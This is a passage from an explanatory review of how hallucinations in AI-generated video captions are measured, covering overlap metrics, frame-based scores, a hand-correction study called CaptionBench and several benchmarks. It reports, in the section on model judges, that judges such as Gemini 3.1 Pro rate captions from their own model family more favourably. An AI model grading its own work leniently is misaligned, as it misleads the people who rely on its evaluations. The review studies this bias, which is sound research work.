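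They found factual errors in 57.0% of the generated sentences but in only 15.2% of the words. So most of the false sentences, like the one about the red bottle, had a few wrong words among many right ones. The table shows how well each overlap score correlated with the paragraph ratings.

| Score | ActivityNet | YouCook2 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.178 | 0.197 |
| METEOR | 0.204 | 0.411 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.170 | 0.361 |
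| CIDEr | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| BERTScore | 0.243 | 0.426 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For CIDEr, that share is about 2%. BERTScore had the highest share on both datasets, but it was only 6% on ActivityNet and 18% on YouCook2.

Most of the scores did better on the cooking videos, probably because of the kind of errors in those captions, 92.7% of which involved objects. The cooking captions were also short, averaging about seven words compared with 13 for ActivityNet, so a wrong ingredient takes up a larger share of the sentence and lowers the score more. The ActivityNet errors were more varied, with 38.3% involving actions and 25.6% involving people, such as the wrong gender or age.

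The 57.0% figure describes models that are several years old, so it isn't an estimate for current ones. But Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still cite the correlations in *CodecCap* as a reason to evaluate long captions by other means, and Khedia and colleagues have since tested overlap scores against reviewers' verdicts on captions from newer models.

### Comparing the caption with the frames

Some scores compare the caption with the image instead of a reference. *CLIPScore* (2021) uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image into one vector, v, and a caption into another, c, which point in similar directions if the two belong together. The score is the cosine similarity between them, with negative values set to zero and the result multiplied by 2.5:

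CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

CLIPScore doesn't use a reference caption, so a true detail doesn't lose points when an annotator left it out. The paper *CLIPScore* reports that the metric agrees more closely with people's judgments than CIDEr or SPICE does. Its advantage is less clear on factual accuracy alone. Liu and Wan also collected accuracy ratings for captions of 200 photographs, and CLIPScore's correlation with those ratings was 0.359, compared with 0.375 for CIDEr.

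*EMScore* (2021) extends the idea to video, with a coarse part and a fine part. The coarse part compares the average of all the frame vectors with the vector for the whole caption. The fine part compares individual words with individual frames and keeps the best matches. In one example, "bubbles" matches frame 106 and "another boy" matches frames 160 and 187.

Liu and Wan adapted this method to create FactVC, a score for factual accuracy. They needed many true and false captions to train it, so they generated them automatically from human-written ones. They made new true captions by translating sentences into German or French and back, or by simplifying them. They made false ones by changing the people, actions, objects or adjectives, or by inserting the kind of garbled text that weak models produce.

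They then adjusted the final layers of CLIP with two training goals. One was to match each video with its own caption rather than with the captions of other videos. The other was to give a true caption a higher similarity to the video (s⁺) than its false version (s⁻), by at least a margin M. The penalty for failing to do so was

max(0, M − s⁺ + s⁻)

which falls to zero once the gap reaches M. The final score gives the coarse part a weight of 0.25 and the fine part 0.75. It measures only how well the video matches the caption's words, not how much of the video the caption covers.

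When FactVC used only the video, its correlation with the paragraph ratings was 0.462 on ActivityNet and 0.408 on YouCook2, compared with 0.305 and 0.346 for EMScore. FactVC was clearly better than the overlap scores on ActivityNet, but METEOR and BERTScore did about as well on YouCook2's cooking videos. When FactVC also used human-written captions, its correlations rose to 0.551 and 0.606, higher than those of any rival score in the study, but it still accounted for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

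FactVC looked much better on artificial errors. The test used 1,900 pairs of paragraphs from the EMScore paper, each made up of a correct description and a copy with a wrong visual detail inserted. Using only the video, FactVC scored the correct paragraph higher in 91.0% of pairs, compared with 86.7% for BERTScore, 77.9% for CIDEr and 56.7% for ROUGE-L. Guessing would give 50%.

BERTScore does well here but has a correlation of 0.243 on real ActivityNet captions, probably because the two paragraphs in each pair here are almost identical, so the inserted error is the main thing that can change the score. Real captions also differ in length, phrasing and choice of detail, and those differences can easily outweigh an error. Similarly, BLEU can distinguish "blue bottle" from "red bottle" when the rest of the sentence is fixed, but it still gives the lowest score to the true sentence about filling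 a cup.

The formulas for scores based on frames also ignore the order of the frames. A clip of someone opening a door, played backwards, shows the door closing. Both versions contain the same frames, so the averages are the same and each word has the same best match. "A person opens the door" therefore gets the same score for both clips, and so does "a person closes the door". Whichever caption scores higher will be right for one clip and wrong for the other. Further training of CLIP couldn't fix this, because the problem is in the formulas.

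These scores are also poor at detecting details attached to the wrong object. Suppose a man in a red shirt hands over a blue bottle, and the caption gives him a blue shirt and a red bottle. Every word in the caption matches something in the frame, and the formula doesn't require a colour and the noun it describes to match the same object. This weakness is less absolute than the one with order, because CLIP processes the whole caption and its vectors may partly reflect which colour goes with which object. However, the score doesn't check those pairings separately.

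### When overlap scores are useful

Overlap scores are useful to developers because a program can score thousands of captions after every change to a model at almost no cost, and it gives the same captions the same score every time.

Overlap scores work better with more references. In a test by Vedantam and colleagues, people decided which of two captions was closer to human-written descriptions of the same image. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, matched their choices 63% of the time with one reference and 77% with five. CIDEr matched them 84% of the time with 48 references. At least one of 48 writers will probably have used "cup" or "fills", so a true paraphrase is more likely to match. However, the test measured similarity to other people's descriptions, not whether the captions were true.

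When one of two captions belonged to a different image, CIDEr scored the correct caption higher 99.7% of the time, but its ranking matched people's only 72.2% of the time when two models had described the same image. A low score can therefore reveal that a caption describes the wrong image, but a high score is weaker evidence that the details are right.

Average scores are more reliable than scores for single captions because good and bad luck in word choice partly cancel out. Banerjee and Lavie saw this in Chinese-to-English translation, where METEOR's correlation with human judgments was 0.964 for whole systems but only 0.331 for individual sentences. For image captions, Anderson and colleagues compared 15 systems and a set of human captions. Average correctness had a correlation of 0.86 with the average METEOR score and 0.81 with the average CIDEr score.

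Rankings of video models by caption-overlap scores are less dependable. In the study by Liu and Wan, BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr all ranked the five cooking-video models in the same order as the annotators' paragraph ratings. But on ActivityNet, the model with the lowest CIDEr score had the second-highest share of correct sentences.

Overlap scores work poorly for many current captions, which run to hundreds of words and often have only one reference each. The caption and its reference both leave out many true details, and they rarely leave out the same ones. Even when the scores rank models correctly, they don't measure how often the captions are wrong. UniVL ranked first among the cooking models on all four scores and had the most accurate captions, yet 43.5% of its sentences contained a factual error.

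## What do people find when they correct video captions by hand?

When someone corrects a caption by hand, the edits record which words were wrong and what the video shows, while an overlap score records neither. CaptionBench, an October 2026 study of video captions by Khedia and colleagues, uses hand correction and includes the clip of one person wiping a wall.

### How the study worked

The researchers collected 196 clips with a median length of ten seconds. Of these, 107 were stock footage, 35 were first-person recordings of household activities, and 54 were internal uploads with no record of their original source. Twelve clips were altered, including nine that were played backwards.

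In August 2026, six models captioned every clip without its sound: Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Turbo and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each clip, each model wrote a one-paragraph overview of about 64 to 95 words and a timeline with a median length of 224 words. The timeline divided the clip into about four windows and described what the camera did and what happened in front of it in each window.

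Twenty-one trained annotators watched the clips and accepted or rejected each overview. If they rejected one, they recorded the types of error and corrected the text, keeping whatever was accurate. They then judged each window in the same way. In total, they gave 1,144 verdicts on overviews, including 392 rejections, and 4,672 verdicts on windows.

Only one annotator worked on each caption. A second person checked the result and changed just 20 overview verdicts, but had seen the annotator's work first, so the study doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree. This matters because two annotators handled 34% of the captions, and some annotators were stricter than others. Beyond what chance would explain, rejection rates varied about as much between annotators as between models.

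The models also weren't tested under identical conditions. Besides the differences in frame sampling, the two Qwen models received compressed copies of large files, and four models got a second attempt when their output had the wrong format. The results therefore compare commercial services as a customer would use them. All the captions came from a single prompt, and only 15 clips lasted thirty seconds or more, so the error rates may not apply to long videos or other prompts.

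All five researchers work at Deccan AI, which sells labelled video and other training data, feedback from human raters, and model evaluation. The company stands to gain if developers conclude that automatic scores are unreliable and human corrections are worth buying, which is close to what the study argues. According to Entrepreneur India's *Deccan AI Bags USD 25 Mn in Series A Round* (2026), its clients include Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fifth of six, so the ranking doesn't appear to favour that client. The researchers published their analysis scripts and offer the captions and corrections on request, but they can't share 89 of the clips.

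### Overlap scores and the annotators' verdicts

Khedia and colleagues used the verdicts to test whether overlap scores can separate good captions from bad ones. They scored each overview against approved descriptions of the same clip from the other models, which were either accepted overviews or corrected versions of rejected ones. They then calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted overview scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

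BLEU-4 had an AUC of 0.510, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.473 to 0.546. A score modelled on CIDEr had an AUC of 0.528 (0.488 to 0.567). With only the corrected versions as references, BLEU-4's AUC fell to 0.479 (0.431 to 0.529). All three intervals include 0.5, so there is no clear evidence that either score does better than guessing.

Using only corrections as references creates an imbalance. Suppose annotators rejected three overviews of a clip, which gives three corrections. The program compares an accepted overview with all three but a rejected one with only two, because it leaves out the overview's own correction. More references mean more chances to match, so the accepted overview has an advantage. Across clips, though, rejected overviews tend to have the advantage, because more of them come from clips with many rejections, which supply more references. The researchers removed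 both effects by comparing accepted and rejected overviews of the same clip against exactly the same references. The AUC for BLEU-4 was then 0.500, and the highest AUC for either score under either choice of references was 0.526.

Another control ranked the overviews by length alone, counting shorter ones as better, and gave an AUC of 0.524. The two scores were therefore no better than a word count, even though accepted and rejected overviews had almost the same median length (85 and 86 words).

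The scores may have failed because the errors usually took up far fewer words than the ordinary differences between two models' captions. The corrections kept a median of 93.5% of the words in the draft. All the references were written by a model or corrected from a model's draft, so the test doesn't show how well the scores would work with references that people wrote from scratch.

BLEU-4 also overrated Qwen3.8-27B, which had the third-highest average score but the lowest share of accepted overviews. This was partly because the references included text from Qwen3.8-Max, a related model with similar wording. When the references came from three other companies' models instead, Qwen3.8-27B dropped to fourth, still ahead of two models that the annotators had rated more highly.

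### What was wrong with the captions

The table shows how many of the 1,144 captions had each type of error in the overview, and how many had it in at least one window of the timeline. A caption can have several types of error.

| Type of error | In the overview | In the timeline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 23.3% | 33.9% | 1.5 |
| Important omission | 11.5% | 17.9% | 1.6 |
| Camera error | 2.7% | 12.8% | 4.7 |
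| Unsupported inference | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.1 |
| Wrong order or timing | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.8 |

Factual errors, such as a wrong person, object, action or number, were by far the most common. Unsupported inferences were much rarer, at 4.9%, but that figure doesn't include every claim that the video fails to support. The category is for claims about matters such as intent and identity, and it isn't clear where an unverifiable physical detail would be counted. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* used a broader category, "invented", for anything the video can't verify. Its example is a caption that places someone "in the school" when the surroundings are impossible to make out.

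All the figures in the table are minimums, because annotators recorded error types only for text they rejected. A doubtful remark about someone's mood, for example, isn't counted if the annotator accepted it.

Camera errors rose much more than the others when annotators went through the timeline. Khedia and colleagues think this is because every window had a field for the camera, so the model had to make a claim about it, whereas an overview could leave the camera out. They think closer reading explains the general increase, since annotators may overlook errors, including camera errors, in a paragraph that otherwise reads well.

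A third explanation is the length of the timeline. The models wrote it separately from the overview, and it was usually more than twice as long. A longer text has more room for errors of every kind, so closer reading may account for less of the general increase than the researchers suggest. But length alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 4.7.

Of the overviews that annotators accepted, 35.1% came with at least one timeline window that the same annotator rejected. The figure ranged from 28.7% for Qwen3.8-27B to 42.5% for Muse Spark 1.2. The overview and timeline are separate texts, so an overview can be accurate even if a window contains an error, which may concern something the overview never mentioned. An accurate summary is therefore weak evidence that the same model's more detailed account is accurate. Conversely, 12.5% of rejected overviews had a timeline with no rejected windows.

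Other tests confirm that models are bad at recognizing camera movement. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, used driving footage and generated videos of still scenes in which only the simulated camera moved. Twelve models chose among six movements, such as panning left or zooming in, and half the models scored no better than chance. People also find some of these distinctions hard. *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video* (2025) notes that a novice may confuse zooming in with moving the camera forward, although training fixes this.

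### How one misreading produces several false claims

In the wall-wiping clip, the rest of Gemini 3.1 Pro's caption followed from its mistake about the two hands. When the bottle left the picture, for example, the caption described the invented second person moving it away and starting to help with the cloth.

The caption makes at least four false claims: that there are two people, that they hold one object each, that the second person comes to help, and that they work on the cloth together. A scorer that counts claims would record these as four errors, although the model misread the scene only once. The caption also missed that the person sprinkled liquid from the bottle over the cloth and cleaned the wall with it, according to the correction. The annotator rejected all three windows of the timeline as well as the overview. The caption described the marble floor, the dark patterned cloth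 and the green bottle correctly, so a reader who checked only the objects would have found little wrong.

The same thing happened in the clip of the small rolling balls, where the model's error about the camera led to a second error about which way the balls rolled. The annotator again rejected the overview and all three windows.

The corrected overview still contains an error. The annotator changed the direction of the balls and removed the word "right", but kept the statement that the camera "pans". A pan turns the camera on the spot, whereas Khedia and colleagues describe the actual movement as a forward dolly, in which the whole camera travels. The quality-control reviewer left the annotation unchanged. As with the corrected captions by Cen and colleagues, a mistake in the draft remained because the annotator was editing existing text.

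If misreadings often spread in this way, errors should cluster in particular captions. The researchers looked at the 250 captions with exactly four windows, where annotators rejected 33.1% of the windows. If each window had failed independently at its model's usual rate, about 54 captions would have had no windows rejected and about four would have had all four rejected. The actual counts were 107 and 34. Spreading errors could explain this pattern, but so could difficult clips or strict annotators, and the study can't separate the three.

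### Why similar accuracy can hide different errors

An acceptance rate counts all rejected overviews the same, whether they have one wrong colour or describe a person who isn't there, so two models can have similar rates for very different reasons. In the table, the shares of accepted overviews and of captions with a major rewrite come from the 172 clips for which all six models had a verdict. The other columns count timeline errors across all captions. A segmentation error is a badly placed window, such as one that merges two events or splits a continuous event.

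| Model | Overviews accepted | Factual error | Omission | Camera error | Segmentation error | Major rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.7% | 24.9% | 16.6% | 10.9% | 12.4% | 5.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.1% | 36.4% | 14.4% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% | 11.3% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 69.8% | 32.1% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 17.9% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 8.7% |
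| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 46.4% | 19.3% | 12.5% | 6.8% | 14.0% |

Most gaps in the acceptance rate are too small to rank the models. The researchers compared all 15 pairs and adjusted for differences that so many comparisons can produce by luck. Only the gaps between Qwen3.8-27B and each of the top four models remained clear.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B had acceptance rates too close to rank in this study, but they made quite different mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B had the most factual errors but the fewest segmentation errors. It often got the timing of an event right but its content wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had fewer factual errors but left out more and divided clips badly. Its captions were also the shortest, and 65% of the corrections to its windows made the text longer. Only 38% did so for Muse Spark 1.2, because annotators more often replaced a wrong claim with a right one of similar length.

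To estimate how badly a window had failed, the researchers compared its text before and after correction:

similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. They counted a similarity below 0.55 as a near-total rewrite, and the last column of the table gives the share of captions with at least one window below that threshold. Muse Spark 1.2 came second on accepted overviews but had the most captions with a near-total rewrite, nearly three times as many as Qwen3.8-Max. Of the corrected windows with a camera error, 21.6% needed a near-total rewrite, compared with 16.0% for factual errors and 5.5% for omissions. The amount of rewriting is only a rough guide to how serious an error is, because changing "opens" to "closes" reverses what happened but barely affects the similarity.

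The type of footage affected some models much more than others. Annotators rejected 52.4% of Qwen3.8-27B's overviews of handheld footage and 26.3% of its overviews of tripod footage. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46.8% and 43.6%. Each group had about 60 captions, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but the gap for Qwen3.8-27B is unlikely to be due to chance.

The study doesn't establish what causes these differences. Some may come from how much of the video each model received, although Muse Spark 1.2 and Kimi K3 had almost the same acceptance rate with 283 and 2,596 input tokens per second of video, respectively. Model size may also matter, since the gap between the two Qwen models was mostly in factual errors, but those models also differed in other ways, including which companies ran them.

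### Do models that leave out more invent less?

CaptionBench found no sign that models that leave out more make fewer false claims. Across the six models, the correlation between the rates of omission and factual error was −0.02 in the timelines. In the overviews it was +0.71, so models that omitted more also tended to make more factual errors, although six models are too few to establish a pattern. Longer overviews were not rejected much more often than shorter ones. Within each model, the correlation between length and rejection was between 0 and 0.14.

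Across all the judged windows, having an omission was almost uncorrelated with having a factual error (−0.01). Among the rejected windows alone, the correlation was −0.52, which could be mistaken for a strong trade-off between the two.

An invented example shows how the false trade-off arises. Suppose 200 of 1,000 windows have a factual error and 100 have an omission, and the two are unrelated. Then 20 windows have both, 180 have only a factual error, 80 have only an omission and 720 have neither. The omission rate is 10% both in windows with a factual error (20 of 200) and in windows without one (80 of 800).

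If we remove the 720 windows with no errors, an omission still occurs in 10% of the windows with a factual error, but now occurs in all 80 of the windows without one. Factual errors seem to prevent omissions only because the comparison excludes windows with neither error. Statisticians call this collider bias. In the real data, windows could also fail for other reasons, such as a camera error, so the false correlation was weaker than in this example.

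Counting the accepted windows removes this bias, but annotators didn't record small omissions or errors in text they accepted, so a weak relationship could go undetected. Khedia and colleagues therefore conclude only that the data show no trade-off.

### Can a model do the annotators' job?

Correcting captions by hand is slow. An alternative is to have a model watch the video and look for errors, but early attempts found few of them. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* tested several models on 500 captions in which people had marked the false words. VideoChat2 found 15.8% of the false tokens, and VideoLLaMA3 found 1.6%. After training on captions with deliberately inserted errors, VideoLLaMA3 found 34.3%, and about two-thirds of the tokens it marked were false.

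Khedia and colleagues gave the videos to a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had it list the important errors in captions from five of the models, including its own. They then checked whether accepted overviews had fewer listed errors than rejected ones. The AUC was 0.558, with an interval of 0.519 to 0.597. This was the only automatic score in the study that was clearly better than guessing, though by a small margin. The test somewhat disadvantaged Gemini because its error count covered both the overview and the timeline, while the human verdict concerned the overview alone.

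The researchers also had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare its list with the annotator's edits and decide whether the annotator had missed anything. Kimi K3 did the same for 130 captions. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the two models disagree, at most one can be right, so a model's report of a missed error isn't enough to overrule an annotator.

Each judge found the fewest errors in captions from its own model family. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed an average of 1.19 errors per caption in its own captions and between 1.64 and 2.48 in the other models' captions. Kimi K3 listed an average of 0.48 in its own and 0.74 in the others. Gemini's captions are short, so they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. But the annotators accepted a smaller share of Gemini's overviews and windows than of those from any other model it judged, so better captions can't explain the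 low error count Gemini gave itself.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency on a larger scale. Twelve models each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images, and each then scored all the captions. After the researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall, all 12 models rated their own captions more highly than the judges as a group did. Some also favoured captions from related models.

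*Play Favorites* (2025) tested models that judge text and found this bias in several GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly at all in two weaker Claude models. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Koyama and colleagues report that combining several judges' scores weakened the bias without lowering their agreement with people's scores. But if every judge mistakes a forward camera movement for rolling balls, combining their scores won't reveal the error.

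## How can invented details be counted directly?

In CaptionBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for errors in captions by watching the videos. Most direct tests of hallucination make checking easier. *SmartSight* (2025) divides these tests into caption-based and question-based. In caption-based tests, a model describes a video freely and a checker compares its statements with a human-written reference. In question-based tests, the model answers questions about the video with known answers.

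### From lists of objects to whole sentences

CHAIR counts the objects that a caption mentions but the photograph doesn't show. *Thinking Hallucination for Video Captioning* (Ullah and Mohanta, 2022) introduced COAHA, a similar measure for video that also covers actions. COAHA finds objects and actions in the generated caption that aren't in the reference captions. It adds a penalty for each one based on how far its meaning is from the objects and actions in the references, then divides the total by the references' average length. Saying "mug" therefore adds little if the references say "cup". But if the video shows a dog, a caption that mentions a cat gets a smaller penalty than one that mentions a lorry, although both are false. Like CHAIR, COAHA ignores colours, numbers and the order of events.

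Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, check every sentence of a description, so their method can cover any kind of detail. A model judge, GPT-4o, receives the model's caption and a human-written caption, but not the video. Its task is to recognize entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, guarantees that another is true. It gives each sentence in the model's caption three labels:

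- The type is a summary, a visual description ("The kitchen has white tiles") or a dynamic action ("She opens the fridge").
- The verdict is "entailed" if the reference supports the sentence, "contradictory" if the reference conflicts with it, and "undetermined" if the reference does neither.
- The evidence is the number of the reference line that supports the sentence, if there is one.

The program adds a penalty of 1 for each sentence that the reference doesn't support, whether the verdict is "contradictory" or "undetermined". It adds no penalty for a supported summary, visual description or action, but it adds 0.1 for each pair of supported actions that the caption puts in the wrong order.

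Suppose the reference has five lines: (1) a woman opens the fridge, (2) she closes a window, (3) she pours milk into a glass, (4) she drinks it, and (5) the kitchen has white tiles. A model writes six sentences.

| Model's sentence | Type | Verdict | Reference line | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman opens the fridge. | Action | Entailed | 1 | 0 |
| She pours milk into a glass. | Action | Entailed | 3 | 0 |
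| She closes the window. | Action | Entailed | 2 | 0.1 |
| She drinks the milk. | Action | Entailed | 4 | 0 |
| The kitchen has white tiles. | Visual description | Entailed | 5 | 0 |
| A cat is sitting on the counter. | Visual description | Undetermined | None | 1 |

The total is 1.1, with 1 for the cat and 0.1 for closing the window after pouring the milk instead of before.

### How the program matches sentences with the reference

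The judge may link an action to the wrong line of the reference, which would make correct sentences look out of order. To limit the damage, the program considers other matches and looks for a cheap combination. It fills in a table with one row for each of the caption's sentences and one column for each reference line. The entry D(i, j) is the lowest cost it has found for the first i sentences if it matches sentence i with line j:

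D(i, j) = C(i, j) + minₖ [D(i − 1, k) + order penalty]

C(i, j) is the cost of the sentence itself. For a supported action, it is 0 at the line the judge gave as evidence and 1 at any other line. The order penalty is 0.1 times the number of earlier actions that the program matched to a line after j. The lowest entry in the last row is the cost of the whole caption.

Suppose a man waves at the start and end of a video, with twelve other actions in between. A model leaves out the first wave, describes the twelve actions in the right order and ends with the second wave, but the judge links that last sentence to the opening line. The wave now seems out of order with all twelve actions, which would add a penalty of 1.2, or 0.1 per pair. Matching it with the final line instead adds a penalty of only 1, so the program does that. This option makes a difference only when a sentence is out of order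 with more than ten others.

### Why the cost is not a share of false sentences

Longer captions have more chances to go wrong, so Rawal and colleagues divide the cost by the highest possible cost for a caption of that kind:

hallucination cost = observed cost / [(n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2] × 100

Here n is the number of sentences, d is the number of supported actions, and d(d − 1)/2 is the number of pairs those actions can form. In the kitchen example, n is 6 and d is 4, so the maximum is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. The caption's hallucination cost is 1.1/2.6, or 42%, although only one of its six sentences (17%) is false.

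The two figures differ because supported actions add very little to the maximum. If the four actions had been supported visual descriptions, the maximum would have been 6 and the cost 17%. A caption with one supported action and one false sentence has a maximum of 1, so its cost is 100%. Rawal and colleagues do not make this distinction clear when they write that their best model produces "up to 40% hallucinated content".

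The method also scores each sentence as a unit. "She picks up a blue cup" gets a penalty of 1 if only the colour is wrong, the same as a sentence about an event that never happened. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* proposes marking the exact words that are false, which would distinguish these cases.

An empty caption contains no false statements, so Rawal and colleagues also calculate an omission cost by reversing the comparison. The judge checks whether the model's caption supports each human-written sentence and counts unsupported sentences as omissions.

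### Results from 2025 and 2026

The ARGUS test has 500 videos averaging 26 seconds, with reference captions averaging 477 words. Rawal and colleagues tested 23 models, usually with 16 frames from each video and the instruction "Describe the video in great detail." Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%, followed by GPT-4o and its smaller version at about 44%. The 4-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 had the highest, at 80%.

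The omission cost shows which models avoid errors by writing less about the video. LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination cost of 59% without preference training and 45% with it, but the preference-trained version had an omission cost of 85%, compared with around 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across all the models, the two costs had a correlation of 0.65, so models that invented more also tended to leave out more. CaptionBench found the same tendency in its short overviews.

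Order penalties made up no more than about 4% of the cost for any model, so the matching procedure has little effect on the results. Errors about actions fell faster than errors about visual details as models got stronger. In summary sentences, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o made slightly more errors than some weaker models, because they tended to interpret motives, atmosphere and mood.

Gong, Sun and Liu ran the same test on five open-weight systems in *Beneath the Scores* (2026). Hallucination costs ranged from 51% to 66% and omission costs from about 82% to 84%. None matched the best result from 2025. These systems aren't among the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models can do.

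### Real details that the reference omits

Like the *video-SALMONN 2* evaluation, *ARGUS* (2025) counts a true detail as a hallucination if the reference doesn't support it. Its appendix gives the example of a flower in the background that the annotator didn't mention. However, the judge accepts some small additions, such as "running fast" where the reference says "running", and the long references leave out less than short ones would.

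To check the verdicts, 26 graduate students watched some of the clips and read the judge's decision on each sentence. On average, they agreed with 91.26% of the decisions in each clip. They disagreed with the judge on nearly nine of every 100 sentences, and in eight of those the judge had marked a hallucination but the students found support for the sentence in the video. If the judge had marked 40 of the 100 sentences as hallucinations, one in five of those marks would have been wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because the students saw each decision before giving their own opinion.

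About two-thirds of the errors were "undetermined" and one-third "contradictory", and the undetermined share was larger for better models. Rawal and colleagues conclude that models fabricate content more often than they contradict the video. However, the judge had only the reference, so "undetermined" includes both invented details, like the cat, and real details missing from the reference, like the flower. The share could be larger for better models partly because they describe more real details that the annotators left out.

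The references may also be biased towards GPT-4o. It drafted most of them before people corrected them, and it was both the judge and one of the models tested. Rawal and colleagues tried four other judges, whose results correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92 to 0.97. A strong bias in the judging is therefore unlikely, but the references could still be biased because every judge used the same ones.

### Counting events

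A sentence can contain one event or several, so some tests count events instead of sentences. DREAM-1K contains 1,000 short clips with human-written descriptions. Its scoring method, AutoDQ, uses a language model to list the events in the generated description and in the reference. It then calculates precision and recall as METEOR does, but counts supported events instead of matching words. If a model describes ten events and the reference supports eight, its precision is 80%. As in ARGUS, the other two events may still have happened in the clip.

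*NOAH* (2025) reports an event rate, the share of described events that are hallucinated, and a caption rate, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated event. Suppose a model writes ten captions with ten events each, and ten of the 100 events are hallucinated. The event rate is 10% however the errors are distributed. The caption rate is 100% if every caption has one hallucinated event, but only 10% if all ten are in the same caption. The caption rate is more useful to someone who needs to know how many captions they can use without correction.

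### Answering questions from the caption alone

VCapsBench and VidCapQA test a caption by giving it to a language model that hasn't received the video and asking the model questions about what happened. The model can answer them if the caption is accurate and complete enough.

For VidCapQA, Lin and colleagues started with 9,443 multiple-choice questions from eight existing video tests. They had two language models try each question with no video or caption, and dropped any question that either model answered correctly. They then had three video models check the answer key, and selected 1,000 questions on 14 subjects, such as counting, camera movement and the path of an object. The language model that reads the caption chooses from four options or answers "unknown" if the caption contains nothing relevant.

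Lin and colleagues give the accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions as 51.8% in one place and 47.9% in another. For captions by ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, accuracy was 50.9% overall, ranging from 78.6% for questions about the video as a whole to 14.5% for questions about rotation. When Seed 2.0 Pro described each second separately, overall accuracy rose to 57.6%, but the text was much longer and more repetitive.

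Accuracy in this test doesn't distinguish invented details from omitted ones. If the cup is blue and the caption calls it red, the language model will choose the wrong colour. If the caption doesn't mention the colour, the model should answer "unknown". Both answers lower accuracy by the same amount, so telling them apart requires the share of "unknown" answers. The test also misses false details that the questions don't cover.

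### Why VideoHallucer asks questions in pairs

Question-based tests don't need a reference caption, and if every answer is yes or no, they don't need a model judge either. *POPE*, an early example for images, uses questions about whether a particular object is present. But a model can get many yes-or-no questions right just by favouring one answer.

VideoHallucer, which has 948 videos, reduces this problem by pairing a basic question about something in the video with one about something false. For a clip of a man opening a door, the pair might be "Does the man open the door?" and "Does the man close the door?" The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. If it always says yes, it gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right (½ × ½).

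Three of the five question categories cover relations between objects, the order of events and visual details. *CounterVid* (2026) calls errors in these categories intrinsic, because the model wrongly describes something that is in the video. The other two categories cover extrinsic errors, where the model adds something that isn't there. This distinction is close to the one between distortion and fabrication in the survey of video hallucination.

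Gong and colleagues published VideoHallucer scores for the same five systems in September 2026.

| Model | Basic questions | Questions about false details | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6% | 68.8% | 49.6% |
| VideoMind-7B | 76.3% | 64.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4% | 64.3% | 46.6% |
| Video-R1 | 81.1% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| EVA | 88.3% | 45.8% | 39.1% |

Systems that did better on the basic questions did worse on the false ones, most likely because some systems say "yes" more readily than others. EVA would rank first of the five on a test with only basic questions, but it got the fewest pairs right. Researchers can measure the tendency to say "yes" separately by subtracting the share of correct answers that are "yes" from the share of the model's answers that are "yes". *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations*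 (2026) describes this figure as part of the VideoHallucer results.

Small differences between published VideoHallucer scores may not mean much, because researchers don't all run the test the same way. Gong and colleagues list 1,800 questions, while *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) uses 976 pairs, or 1,952 questions, and gives each of the five categories equal weight.

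### Unusual events and ranked captions

EventHallusion tests whether a model describes what it expects instead of what happens. Its 397 videos average about 11 seconds. Of these, 109 show unusual events throughout, 193 mix unusual events with common ones, and 95 come with misleading questions about events that don't occur. A model should do badly on all three groups if it relies on its language prior, which is what it expects a text to say before it takes the input into account.

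The test has 409 questions, each with two possible answers, and models also write free descriptions of the 302 videos with unusual events. A model judge checks whether each description agrees with the annotated event. The test therefore combines fixed questions with free description, but it checks only one event per description, so other invented details don't affect the score.

In VidHal, which has 1,000 videos, the model ranks several captions of the same video by how much hallucinated content they contain. It therefore has to recognize degrees of error, not just accept or reject a single statement, but it still doesn't have to write anything itself.

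### Sound and first-person video

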